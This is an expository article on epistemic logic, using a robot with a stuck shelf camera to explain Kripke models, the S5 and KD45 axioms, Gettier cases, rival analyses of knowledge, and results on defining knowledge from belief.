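# Belief and knowledge in multi-agent systems when sensors fail

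## Knowledge and belief as operators over possible worlds

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It treats "the agent knows that" and "the agent believes that" as operators on sentences, much as ordinary logic treats "not", and gives exact rules for reasoning with them. Philosophers developed its modern form from the 1950s on. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s to describe networks of programs, robots and other machines that act on partial information. They call any collection of interacting agents a multi-agent system. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) applies the term to both poker games and computer networks.

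A robot is facing an empty warehouse shelf, but its camera is stuck on the reading "occupied". The robot's software treats the camera as sound, so the robot is certain that the shelf is occupied and carries its box elsewhere. Its evidence guarantees only that the shelf is occupied or the camera is broken, and the robot has no internal way to tell which. A description of this robot therefore needs two operators besides plain truth, B for what the robot is certain of and K for what its evidence guarantees.

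The standard account of both operators goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of the subject in 1951, and Hintikka added the interpretation that later work builds on. Hintikka proposed that an attitude such as knowledge or belief divides possible worlds into those compatible with it and those that are not. An agent knows something if it is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information.

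### The shelf example

A possible world is a way things could be that settles every fact under study. For the shelf, the two facts are what is on it and whether the camera works, so there are four worlds. The camera reads "empty" in only one of them.

| World | Shelf | Camera | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | occupied | works | "occupied" |
| w2 | empty | works | "empty" |
| w3 | occupied | stuck | "occupied" |
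| w4 | empty | stuck | "occupied" |

To turn the list into a Kripke model, the usual structure for such logics (after the logician Saul Kripke), one adds two things. A *valuation* V assigns to each basic statement the set of worlds where it is true, so that V(occupied) is {w1, w3}. An *accessibility relation* is a set of ordered pairs of worlds. The pair (w, w′) belongs to it if the agent, when it is in w, leaves w′ open, and a diagram shows the pair as an arrow from w to w′. Each agent has one relation for knowledge, R_K, and another for belief, R_B. The truth conditions are then:

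- a basic statement p is true at w if and only if w is in V(p);
- "not φ" is true at w if and only if φ is not, and "φ and ψ" is true at w if and only if both parts are;
- Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every w′ with an R_K arrow from w;
- Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every w′ with an R_B arrow from w.

The clauses for K and B have the same form, so the whole difference between knowledge and belief has to come from the arrows.

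The robot has the same reading at w1, w3 and w4 and cannot tell these worlds apart, so the knowledge relation R_K has an arrow from each of them to all three. The reading at w2 is "empty", which occurs in no other world, so the only R_K arrow from w2 leads back to w2. For belief, the robot also assumes that its camera works, which rules out w3 and w4. The only R_B arrow from each of w1, w3 and w4 therefore leads to w1, and the only one from w2 still leads to w2.

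| Actual world | K(occupied) | B(occupied) | K(empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | false | true | false |
| w2 | false | false | true |
| w3 | false | true | false |
| w4 | false | true | false |

At w4 the robot falsely believes that the shelf is occupied. The only world compatible with its beliefs is w1, where the shelf is occupied, so B(occupied) is true at w4 even though the shelf there is empty. The belief can be false because R_B does not relate w4 to itself. At w3 the same belief is true, but only by luck.

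K(occupied) is false in every row, including w1, where the camera works and the shelf is occupied. With this camera the robot can never know that a shelf is occupied, because the camera gives the same reading at w4, where the shelf is empty. At w2 the camera reads "empty", which a camera stuck at "occupied" cannot do, so the robot knows that the shelf is empty and that the camera works.

Nor is the robot at w4 without any knowledge. It knows that the shelf is either occupied or empty, without knowing which. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, make the general point with formulas: K(p or not p) is true everywhere, while "K(p) or K(not p)", which amounts to knowing whether p, can fail. The robot at w4 also knows a more useful thing, that *if* the camera works then the shelf is occupied, since this conditional is true at w1, w3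 and w4 alike. (One can define belief itself from conditionals of this kind.)

Here B stands for certainty. *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (Aucher, 2014) adopts the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen's distinction between weak belief, which is thinking something more probable than not, and strong belief, which is giving it probability 1. Joining strong beliefs with "and" always gives another strong belief, but this can fail for weak beliefs. Someone considering a fair lottery thinks each ticket will probably lose, but is certain that one of them will win, and so does not believe that every ticket will lose. Anything defined as truth in all accessible worlds can be joined in the way strong beliefs can, so only strong belief fits the operator B. A robot that gave its camera a two per cent chance of being stuck would have to treat w3 and w4 as possible, and so would not believe,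 in this sense, that the shelf is occupied.

### The axioms and their conditions on the arrows

Logicians describe K and B by axioms. Each axiom in the table below except the first corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation, and □ stands for either K or B.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on the arrows | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | none | If it knows that an empty shelf has room for a box, and knows that the shelf is empty, it knows that there is room |
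| T | □φ → φ | reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself | If it knows that the shelf is empty, the shelf is empty |
| D | □φ → ¬□¬φ | serial: at least one arrow leaves every world | It is never certain both that the shelf is occupied and that it is not |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | transitive: if x → y and y → z, then x → z | If it is certain that the shelf is occupied, it is certain that it is certain |
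| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | Euclidean: if x → y and x → z, then y → z | If it does not know that the shelf is occupied, it knows that it does not know |

(The letter K names both an operator and an axiom.) An axiom holds in all models built on a given pattern of arrows if and only if the pattern meets the axiom's condition. For axiom T, the condition is that every world has an arrow to itself. If the pattern meets this condition and □φ is true at w, then φ is true at every world that an arrow from w reaches, including w itself, so T holds. If some world w has no arrow to itself, let φ be a statement that is true everywhere except at w. Then □φ is true at w but φ is false there, so T fails. The R_B arrows give an example at w4, with "occupied" as φ. World w3 also has no R_B arrow to itself, and T fails there for "the camera works", which the robot is certain of in all four worlds.

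An attitude is *factive* if one can hold it only toward truths. Knowledge is factive, and hardly anyone disputes the corresponding axiom, T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka and Fagin et al. both distinguish belief from knowledge by the failure of T for belief.

The usual system for knowledge, S5, consists of K, T and 5, often with 4 listed for clarity. It suits knowledge because the arrows of R_K connect worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. No agent can tell a world from itself. If the robot cannot tell w1 from w4, it cannot tell w4 from w1 either. And if it has the same reading at w1 and w3, and the same reading at w3 and w4, then it has the same reading at w1 and w4. A relation with these three properties is an *equivalence relation*, and it divides the worlds into separate cells, here {w2} and {w1, w3, w4}.

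Axioms T and 5 are enough to make the accessibility relation an equivalence relation. If x → y, then reflexivity gives x → x, and the Euclidean condition applied to these two arrows gives y → x, so the relation is symmetric. If x → y and y → z, then symmetry gives y → x, and the Euclidean condition applied at y gives x → z. The relation is therefore transitive, so axiom 4 follows from T and 5.

The usual system for belief is KD45, which replaces axiom T with D. A world no longer needs an arrow to itself, so the actual world may not be among those the agent considers possible. Consistency now requires its own axiom, D. T already guaranteed it, because a world with an arrow to itself has at least one arrow. Axioms 4 and 5 stay, on the assumption that an agent has full access to its own certainties even when it is wrong about the shelf.

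In a Euclidean relation, any world that an arrow reaches also has an arrow to itself, because using x → y for both arrows in the condition gives y → y. So even without T, which can fail at the actual world, T holds at all the worlds the agent considers possible, and B(Bφ → φ) is a theorem of KD45. The robot is certain that whatever it is certain of is true. At w4 it cannot find its error by examining its own beliefs, because it checks them against w1, where they are all true. It can discover the error only through outside information, such as a new reading or a message from another robot.

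Not everyone accepts S5 for knowledge. Hintikka accepted T and 4 but rejected 5, which gives the weaker system S4, and other authors have argued for systems in between. Critics of axiom 4 include Timothy Williamson, whose objection concerns inexact observation. Someone judging the height of a distant tree by eye may know roughly how tall it is without being in a position to know that they know.

The objection to axiom 5 is more relevant to the shelf example because it concerns agents who are mistaken. Aucher describes a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is really on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, since it isn't, so by axiom 5 she knows that she does not know it. This is an odd thing to say of someone who has no doubt about the day. (Aucher's wording has "Tuesday" at this step, but the formulas and the point of the example require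 Thursday.) Likewise, the robot at w4 is certain that the shelf is occupied, but by the truth conditions it also knows that it does not know this.

Axiom 5 looks wrong if K describes what the professor would honestly report about herself, but it is harmless if K describes what a camera reading rules out. The reading "occupied" leaves w4 possible, and this is equally true at w1, w3 and w4. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues accept that all these axioms are idealisations and defend S5 as a useful one for distributed computing and economics.

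### Where the arrows come from: runs and systems

A philosopher can stipulate the arrows between worlds in an example, but an engineer needs a way to determine them from the machine. Computer scientists adopted an approach that derives them from the states of the components. Halpern and Moses had begun to set out this approach in a 1984 conference paper, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

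Fagin and colleagues assume that each agent is, at any moment, in some *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has access to. The environment's state contains everything else that is relevant. With n agents, a *global state* is a tuple (s_e, s_1, …, s_n) of the environment's state and each agent's local state. A *run* is a function from times to global states and describes one complete history. A *system* is a non-empty set of runs, representing all the histories that the modeller allows. A *point* is a pair (r, m) of a run and a time, and points serve as the possible worlds. Agent i cannot tell two points apart exactly when it has the same local state at both.

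"Having the same local state as" is an equivalence relation, so every model of this kind satisfies S5. In the shelf example, the environment's state records what is on the shelf and whether the camera works, and the robot's local state is the reading. Three of the four global states share the local state "occupied", and they form the cell {w1, w3, w4}. Fagin and colleagues similarly remark that a model of sensors observing some terrain may have to include features of the terrain.

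Once the model includes time, what the robot knows also depends on its memory and on the modeller's assumptions about faults. Suppose its local state holds the whole log of readings, and the system contains only runs in which a stuck camera has been stuck from the start. If the log is "empty", then "occupied", the robot knows that the shelf is occupied, because no run with a stuck camera produces this log. It could never know this from a single reading. If the modeller adds runs in which the camera jams halfway through, the same log no longer rules out an empty shelf, so the robot does not know that the shelf is occupied. The robot itself is unchanged, but its evidence is now judged against a larger set of runs.

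Fagin and colleagues work through an example in which a sender has to pass one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose any message in either direction. The sender repeats the bit every round until an acknowledgement arrives. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends acknowledgements forever. The sender's local state contains only its bit, plus a mark if an acknowledgement has arrived, and the receiver's is either blank or the bit. The receiver has the bit at every point where the sender's state includes the mark, so a sender in that state knows that the bit got through. The receiver never knows that an acknowledgement got through, because its local state is the same whether or not the sender has received one. The modeller decides what the local states include, such as whether the receiver also counts messages, and Fagin and colleagues admit that making these choices well is more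 art than science.

With several agents, each has its own cells over the same set of worlds. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, there are three variables x, y and z, each 0 or 1. Processor a reads x and y, and processor b reads y and z. Processor a cannot distinguish two worlds that agree on x and y. So a knows the value of y but not the value of z, and a knows that b knows the value of z. Nested statements like this last one need no new definitions, because we evaluate the inner operator along b's arrows at each world that a's arrows reach.

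Local states are enough to determine the arrows for knowledge but not those for belief, because a reading of "occupied" does not favour w1 over w4. The modeller also has to specify which cases the agent takes seriously. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* does this with a plausibility measure that depends on the agent's local state. For the shelf, such a measure would rank worlds with a working camera as more plausible than worlds with a stuck one. In their framework, knowledge satisfies S5, belief satisfies axioms K, 4 and 5, and an agent believes whatever it knows. This last property also holds in the shelf model, because every R_B arrow is also an R_K arrow.

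### The outside modeller and the perfect reasoner

Only someone who can see the whole model can call the robot's belief at w4 false. Aucher calls this standpoint the perfect external approach, in which a modeller other than the agent describes the agent's state and has complete access to it. The robot has only its reading and cannot tell from it that w4 is the actual world. Aucher points out that for a modeller who reasons from the inside, as the robot must, the logic of belief is S5, including T, because nobody can distinguish what they are now certain of from what is true. He finds it odd that nearly all theories of artificial agents take the external view, even though they are meant to be built into machines, which have to reason from within.

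The external view makes it easy to apply the operators to simple devices. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes machine knowledge as an external notion based on information, and Fagin and colleagues are willing to ascribe knowledge even to wires. On this reading, a robot knows that the shelf is empty if and only if its local state occurs only in worlds where the shelf is empty. The robot need not be aware of anything or have any sentence stored in its memory.

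This also softens the best-known objection to the approach, the problem of *logical omniscience*. In any Kripke model an agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows, and the same goes for belief. This results from axiom K together with the rule that if a formula is valid, then so is "the agent knows it". van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar, and who must therefore know what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. People and computers with limited time don't know everything that follows from what they know. Much of cryptography depends on an intruder being unable to work out the prime factors of a large number they have, even though the number determines those factors.

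In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi observe that the idealisation is harmless for many kinds of analysis, because the system's designer ascribes knowledge to the agents without assuming that they compute it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* calls this implicit knowledge, meaning what follows from an agent's information whether or not the agent draws the conclusion. In 1975, Hintikka tried to avoid the idealisation by letting agents leave open "impossible" worlds, in which the laws of logic fail and a contradiction can go unnoticed.

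In work on broken sensors, the idealisation of perfect reasoning helps by ruling out reasoning errors, so when the robot at w4 is wrong, the fault lies with the camera and with the robot's trust in it. The drawback is that the robot also believes everything that follows logically from a bad reading. If it is certain that the shelf is occupied, it is equally certain that there is no room for its box, that a stock record showing the shelf as empty is out of date, and that a second robot reporting an empty shelf is mistaken.

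## True belief without knowledge: a stuck sensor that happens to be right

At w3 the camera is stuck at "occupied" and there is a box on the shelf, so the robot correctly believes that the shelf is occupied. But it would have believed the same if the shelf were empty, so its belief is true only by coincidence. Few people would call this knowledge, but it has proved hard to say exactly what is missing, and the main philosophical accounts of knowledge disagree about w3.

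### The stopped clock and Gettier's cases

In Bertrand Russell's version of the problem, a man looks at a stopped clock that he believes is going, and it happens to show the right time. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, says the man has a true belief about the time but not knowledge. By then Russell could call this the stock example. It comes from his *Human Knowledge* of 1948, according to Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. Like the stopped clock, the stuck camera gives the same reading whatever the facts are. But the clock is right only twice a day, while the camera is right whenever there is a box on the shelf, which in a busy warehouse may be nearly always.

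Russell gave an older example in *Knowledge, Error, and Probable Opinion*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. A man believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B because he thinks the Prime Minister was Balfour. His belief about the initial is true, but only because the Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman. Russell concluded that a true belief is not knowledge if it is deduced from a false one. The robot can hold a true belief of this kind even at w4, where its reading is wrong. From "the shelf is occupied" it can deduce "the shelf is occupied or the charger is free", which is true if the charger is free.

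Griffin points out that Russell used these cases only against the view that knowledge is true belief, and did not try to show that the beliefs were justified. Israel Scheffler later added a justification to the clock case by supposing that the repairer has just returned the clock with an assurance that it is in perfect order. The robot's belief would be justified in the same way if its camera had passed inspection that morning.

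Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) made famous the argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier found versions of this definition in Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. He assumed that someone can be justified in believing a falsehood, and that someone who is justified in believing P and deduces Q from it is justified in believing Q.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He deduces "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona", picking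 the city at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's conclusions in both cases are true and justified, but he doesn't know either of them.

At w3 the robot is certain that its camera works. This belief is false, but it supports the robot's true belief about the shelf.

### Five accounts of knowledge, tested on the shelf

Some accounts of knowledge depend on what the agent would have believed if things had been different. To apply them, we assume that taking a box off the shelf neither breaks nor repairs the camera. The closest world to w1 with an empty shelf is then w2, and the closest to w3 is w4. Knowledge requires truth under all five accounts, so the robot at w4 does not know that the shelf is occupied under any of them. The accounts can differ only about w1 and w3.

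On the **justified true belief** analysis, S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) notes that this "traditional" analysis owes much of its standing to its attackers, and that its wide acceptance is partly a convenient fiction. One school holds that justification depends only on what is inside the agent. On that view, the robot is justified in all of w1, w3 and w4 or in none of them, because its reading is the same in each. If it is justified in trusting a camera that shows no sign of trouble, then by this analysis it knows at both w1 and w3, which makes w3 a Gettier-style counterexample.

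A minority of philosophers reply that real justification guarantees truth. If we also assume that justification is internal, the robot at w4 is not justified, because its belief is false. But then it is not justified at w1 either, and a working camera no longer helps it know that a shelf is occupied. The operator K from the S5 model gives the same result.

The no-false-premise account adds a fourth condition to the three above, that S did not infer P from any falsehood. The robot therefore knows P at w1, where its premise that the camera works is true, but not at w3, where that premise is false.

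The usual counterexample is a belief that seems to come directly from perception, without inference. James sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. His belief is justified, and it is true because a real dog is standing a few feet away, out of sight. A defender can reply that James relies on an unstated assumption that what he sees is a real dog, much as the man who looks at the clock assumes that it is going. But this reply requires an account of when an unstated assumption counts as a premise. A robot with a camera might store "camera works" as an explicit premise, or it might simply copy each reading into its list of beliefs. The R_B arrows are the same in both designs, so Wampler-Doty, in *Introducing a Logic of False Lemmas*, adds to the usual logic a belief basis from which the agent generates its other beliefs.

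Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that adding conditions in this way will always fail if they are independent of truth. She takes a justified false belief that meets the added condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. In the shelf example, the belief is false at w4, and placing a box on the shelf turns w4 into w3 without changing the robot or the camera. So if a condition concerns only the robot and its equipment, and the robot meets it at w4, the robot also meets it at w3. The next two accounts instead concern how the belief would vary with what is on the shelf.

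**Sensitivity.** Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, replaces justification with two conditions:

- if P were not true, S would not believe that P;
- if P were true, S would believe that P.

The first of these is the sensitivity condition. The robot meets it at w1, because if the shelf were empty, the robot would be at w2 and would believe "empty". The robot fails it at w3, because if the shelf were empty, the robot would be at w4 and would still believe "occupied". The robot meets the second condition at both w1 and w3, and a camera stuck at "occupied" meets it perfectly.

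The second condition rules out other cases. In one Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers truthfully report that a dictator is dead, and later all of them falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and keeps believing the truth. Nozick does not count this as knowledge, since the man would have believed the denials if he had heard them. A robot whose radio was off during a false correction would be in the same position.

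The best-known objection to sensitivity comes from Keith DeRose. At w1 the robot's belief that the shelf is occupied is sensitive, but its belief that it is *not* looking at an empty shelf through a stuck camera is not sensitive, because if that belief were false, the robot would be at w4 and would still hold it. On the sensitivity account, the robot would therefore know that the shelf is occupied without knowing that it is not at w4, although the second follows from the first. DeRose calls such combinations abominable. Axiom K rules them out for any operator defined as truth in all accessible worlds. In his 1981 book, Nozick accepts the result and denies that knowledge always extends to known consequences, but most philosophers have taken it as a reason to reject sensitivity.

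Another of the book's replies, more useful for sensors, is to keep the method of forming the belief fixed. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her that he was well and she would still believe it, so her belief seems insensitive, yet she plainly knows. With the method fixed, we ask what she would have believed by looking at him if he were ill. A later account, *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, applies the test to the reasons for the belief, requiring that they would not obtain if the belief were false. The robot's reason is the sensor reading. At w1 an empty shelf would not have produced the reading "occupied", but at w3 it would have.

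**Safety.** Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999 that knowledge requires a safe belief, one that is true in every nearby world where the agent holds it. At w1 the robot knows, unless both the camera could easily have jammed and the shelf could easily have been empty. In that case w4, where the robot's belief is false, would be nearby.

Whether the belief in w3 is safe depends on how easily the shelf could have been empty. If someone could easily have taken the box away, w4 is nearby and the belief is unsafe. But if the staff refill the shelf the moment it empties, no nearby world has an empty shelf, so the belief is safe even though the camera is useless. Sensitivity gives a better answer here because it depends on what the robot would have believed if the shelf had been empty, however unlikely that is.

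Juan Comesaña's counterexample describes apparent knowledge without safety. Judy gives all the guests at a Halloween party the same correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the party will move. One guest nearly wears a realistic Michael costume but decides against it. He seems to know from Judy where the party is, yet he could easily have been wrong. A defender of safety can say that the possibility in which he wears the costume is not close enough in the relevant respect, but must then explain which respects are relevant. Timothy Williamson, who accepts a safety requirement, concedes that one may have to decide whether someone knows before deciding whether the belief is safe, which makes safety hard to use as a test of a camera.

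The simplest reliability account says that S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and a reliable cognitive process produced the belief. A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. On this account, the robot has knowledge at w1 if its kind of camera is generally accurate.

At w3, whether the process counts as reliable depends on how one describes it. "Reading a camera of this make" may be highly reliable. If 95 of every 100 shelves in the warehouse are occupied, even "reading this stuck camera" gives true beliefs 95 per cent of the time, although the camera is wrong about every empty shelf. "Telling empty shelves from occupied ones with this camera" is unreliable, because the camera gives the same reading for both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this difficulty, called the generality problem, among the standard objections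 to reliabilism.

The most famous counterexample is Barn County, which Carl Ginet devised and Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry drives through a district full of barn façades that look real from the road, and by chance he looks at its only real barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, but he seems not to know. Supporters of a related theory, which says that a belief is knowledge if the believer is right because of skill, reply in different ways. Some say that Henry has lost his ability to recognise barns while he is in that county. Sosa accepts that Henry knows, but says that he lacks a further, "reflective" kind of knowledge. On this theory the robot at w3 does not know, because skill plays no part in its being right.

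| Account | w1: works, occupied | w3: stuck, occupied | w4: stuck, empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | knows | knows | does not know |
| No false premise | knows | does not know, if "the camera works" is a premise | does not know |
| Sensitivity | knows | does not know | does not know |
| Safety | knows, unless w4 is nearby | depends on how easily the shelf could have been empty | does not know |
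| Reliability | knows | depends on the description of the process | does not know |
| K in the S5 model | does not know | does not know | does not know |

The last row differs from the others at w1. On the five philosophical accounts, the robot can know that the shelf is not empty because its camera is working, even if it cannot tell that the camera is working. K requires the reading itself to rule out every world where the shelf is empty.

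Sensitivity gives the clearest result for w3. It requires a reading that changes when the fact changes, which is what an engineer would want from a sensor. A belief can be sensitive while a logical consequence of it is not, which is a good reason not to define K by sensitivity, but sensitivity is still a reasonable test of a camera.

### What belief and fact leave undetermined

A designer may hope to avoid these disputes by computing what a robot knows from what it believes and what is true. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, worked out when this is possible. They assume that belief satisfies KD45, that an agent believes whatever it knows, and that an agent that believes something knows that it believes it. They distinguish three ways in which a logic might define knowledge from belief:

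- *Explicit definition*: the logic has a theorem of the form Kp ↔ δ, where the formula δ does not mention K.
- *Implicit definition*: the logic leaves only one possible K once B is given, so any two knowledge operators that satisfy it are equivalent.
- *Reduction*: adding some definition Kp ↔ δ to the logic of belief yields all the theorems about knowledge, without adding any new ones about belief alone.

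Knowledge can be explicitly defined in terms of belief exactly when it is both implicitly definable by belief and reducible to it. Halpern and colleagues proved that no explicit definition exists for S5 knowledge or any weaker kind. Of the two systems they study most closely, S5 knowledge is implicitly definable but not reducible, while S4.4 knowledge is reducible but not implicitly definable.

| Knowledge | Reduction to belief | Implicit definition | Explicit definition |
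|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | no | yes | no |
| S4.4 | yes, as true belief | no | no |

S4.4 lies between S4 and S5. It keeps axioms T and 4 but limits axiom 5 to truths: if φ is true and the agent does not know φ, then it knows that it does not know φ. The definition that works for S4.4, and for every weaker logic of knowledge, is the simplest one imaginable:

Kφ ↔ (φ ∧ Bφ)

A designer who adopts this definition needs only the robot's beliefs and the facts, but must then count the robot at w3 as knowing that the shelf is occupied. Halpern and colleagues take this to suggest that neither S4.4 nor anything weaker can be the true logic of knowledge. That conclusion is a little strong, because their theorem shows that true belief satisfies the S4.4 axioms, but the axioms do not force knowledge to be true belief, which is why implicit definition fails. Someone who holds that knowledge obeys S4 can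 still require more of it than the axioms express, but a designer cannot rely on those axioms to exclude robots that are right by luck.

No formula about beliefs and facts can explicitly define S5 knowledge. The proof uses a model with three worlds, which we can illustrate with a robot that has one of two sensors for detecting a box on a shelf. At world a, the shelf holds a box and the robot has a scale that registers weight only when a box is there. At world b, the shelf also holds a box, but the robot has a camera that might be stuck. World c is like b except that the camera is stuck and the shelf is empty. The robot believes "occupied" at all three worlds. It knows this at a, where its evidence rules out every other world, but not at b, where it cannot rule out c. Yet the shelf is occupied at both a and b, and the robot has the same beliefs about the shelf, the same beliefs about those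 beliefs, and so on. Any formula built from these facts and beliefs therefore has the same truth value at a and b, so none can be equivalent to "the robot knows that the shelf is occupied".

In the positive result for S5, Halpern and colleagues show that the belief arrows determine the knowledge arrows. Two worlds are linked by R_K exactly when both have an R_B arrow to the same world, which may be one of the two. On the shelf, w1, w3 and w4 all have an R_B arrow to w1, while w2 has one only to itself. The rule therefore gives the cells {w1, w3, w4} and {w2}, the same cells that came from the readings. Applying the rule requires the robot's belief arrows at *every* world, including worlds where the camera is stuck. A designer with the specification and a list of possible faults may have this information, but an observer who sees only the beliefs and facts of the actual world does not.

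Adding justification to true belief is not enough by itself to define knowledge. Suppose we also describe the robot with an operator J for "justified", which has any axioms that S5 allows, but no axiom connects J with B. Halpern and colleagues prove that S5 knowledge is still not reducible to belief and justification. A "self-test passed" flag could help define what the robot knows only if we stated how the flag relates to the robot's belief about the shelf.

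They also define luck without using distances between worlds. A true belief in φ is lucky if the logic allows a false belief in φ. By this definition, S5 knowledge is KD45 belief with no possibility of luck. The definition is strict, because the robot's belief counts as lucky at w1 as well as at w3.

### Whether a device can know anything

Fagin and colleagues were willing to ascribe knowledge even to wires, and Frans Voorbraak defended a similarly broad use of the word. His "objective knowledge", as Aucher quotes him, "applies to any agent which is capable of processing information", including a thermostat or a television receiver.

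A thermostat closes a contact when the room is below 19 degrees. If the thermostat always works in the model, a closed contact occurs only in cold rooms, so the thermostat knows that the room is cold. If the modeller adds worlds where the contact has welded shut, a closed contact also occurs in warm rooms, and the thermostat no longer knows this. An open contact still guarantees a warm room, since a welded contact cannot open. The camera's two readings have the same asymmetry.

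Luciano Floridi's notion of "being informed" has a similar purpose. He intends it for computers, robots, companies and other organisations. Its logic drops axiom 4, so a thermostat can be informed that the room is cold without being informed that it is informed.

Whether this counts as knowledge is debatable. Héctor-Neri Castañeda remarked in 1964 that Hintikka's K did not seem to match any sense of "know" that philosophers had discussed. The five accounts above all require belief, and it is doubtful that a thermostat believes anything. Reliabilism accommodates such devices most easily, and Fred Dretske recommended it partly because it allows for knowledge in animals. Edward Craig thought the purpose of the concept of knowledge was to identify reliable informants. By that standard, a stuck camera is a bad informant even when it is right.

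The choice of term matters little in engineering, as long as engineers can check a claim such as "the thermostat knows that the room is cold" against the specification and the list of faults.

### Why one correct answer proves so little

Suppose an inspector walks up to the shelf, sees a box, and finds that the robot believes "occupied". The inspector records the same reading, belief and shelf contents at w1 and w3, so any test that uses only this record gives the same result for the working camera and the stuck one. Inspecting the box more accurately would not help, because the box is the same in both worlds.

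The comparison can expose the fault only when the shelf is empty, because the robot then believes "empty" at w2 and "occupied" at w4. If 95 of every 100 shelves are occupied and the inspector picks one at random, a stuck camera passes the check 95 per cent of the time. It would pass twenty independent checks about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20), but a single check at a shelf known to be empty would expose it.

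## Why the usual axioms for knowledge and belief cannot all hold together

In the shelf model, knowledge satisfies S5 and belief satisfies KD45 without conflict. A conflict appears once we add two plausible links between them: that an agent believes whatever it knows, and that an agent who is certain of something is also certain that it knows it. An argument that seems to go back to Lenzen (1978) shows that no agent can then have a false belief, which rules out the robot at w4, since it is certain that an empty shelf is occupied.

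### From a false belief to a contradiction

Halpern (1996), in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, restates the argument. It uses axiom T for knowledge and four other premises:

- *negative introspection*, which is axiom 5 for knowledge: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ;
- *consistency* of belief: ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ);
- the *entailment property*, that what is known is believed: Kφ → Bφ;
- *positive certainty*, that what is believed is believed to be known: Bφ → BKφ.

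Let p be "the shelf is occupied", and put the robot at w4.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬p ∧ Bp | the robot's belief is false |
| 2 | BKp | positive certainty, from Bp |
| 3 | ¬Kp | axiom T, since p is false |
| 4 | K¬Kp | negative introspection, from line 3 |
| 5 | B¬Kp | entailment property, with ¬Kp in place of φ |
| 6 | contradiction | lines 2 and 5 violate consistency |

The proof uses the falsity of p only at line 3, to show that the robot does not know p. Any other reason for ¬Kp would also work. The premises therefore also exclude the robot at w3, whose belief is true by luck, and even the robot at w1, whose camera works but whose reading does not rule out a stuck camera. In general, the premises imply Bφ → Kφ. The entailment property gives the converse, Kφ → Bφ, so belief and knowledge are equivalent.

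Both links are well motivated. Aucher traces the entailment property to the analysis of knowledge as a kind of belief in Plato's *Theaetetus*. Positive certainty reflects the idea that being certain feels like knowing. It would follow from KD45 if knowledge were just true belief, because an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ, and so believes "φ is true and I believe it".

Wiebe van der Hoek proved in 1993 that giving up any one of the four premises prevents the collapse, because the other three have a model in which belief differs from knowledge. Because an agent with contradictory certainties would be certain of everything, few authors want to give up consistency, and the dispute is about the other three premises.

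### Giving up "believed to be known"

Positive certainty already fails in the shelf model. At w4 the robot believes that the shelf is occupied, because w1 is the only world it considers plausible. But K(occupied) is false at w1, so BK(occupied) is false at w4, and the robot does not believe that it knows this.

The other premises hold throughout the model. Negative introspection holds because R_K is an equivalence relation, consistency because every world has an R_B arrow, and the entailment property because every R_B arrow is also an R_K arrow.

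Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann gave up positive certainty in 1986, in the first logic to combine operators for knowledge and belief. Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham did the same when they defined belief as knowledge under an assumption, such as the assumption that one's sensors work. Friedman and Halpern also gave it up in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*. Halpern is most sympathetic to this approach because it makes situations relatively easy to model.

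One drawback is that the robot believes an odd conjunction. "The shelf is occupied and I do not know that it is" is true at w1, so the robot believes it at w1, w3 and w4. San discusses the human version in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, "It is raining. But I don't know that it is", which sounds wrong whether or not it is raining. A common explanation is that people should assert only what they know, and nobody can know such a conjunction. Knowing it would require knowing that it is raining, which would make the second half false.

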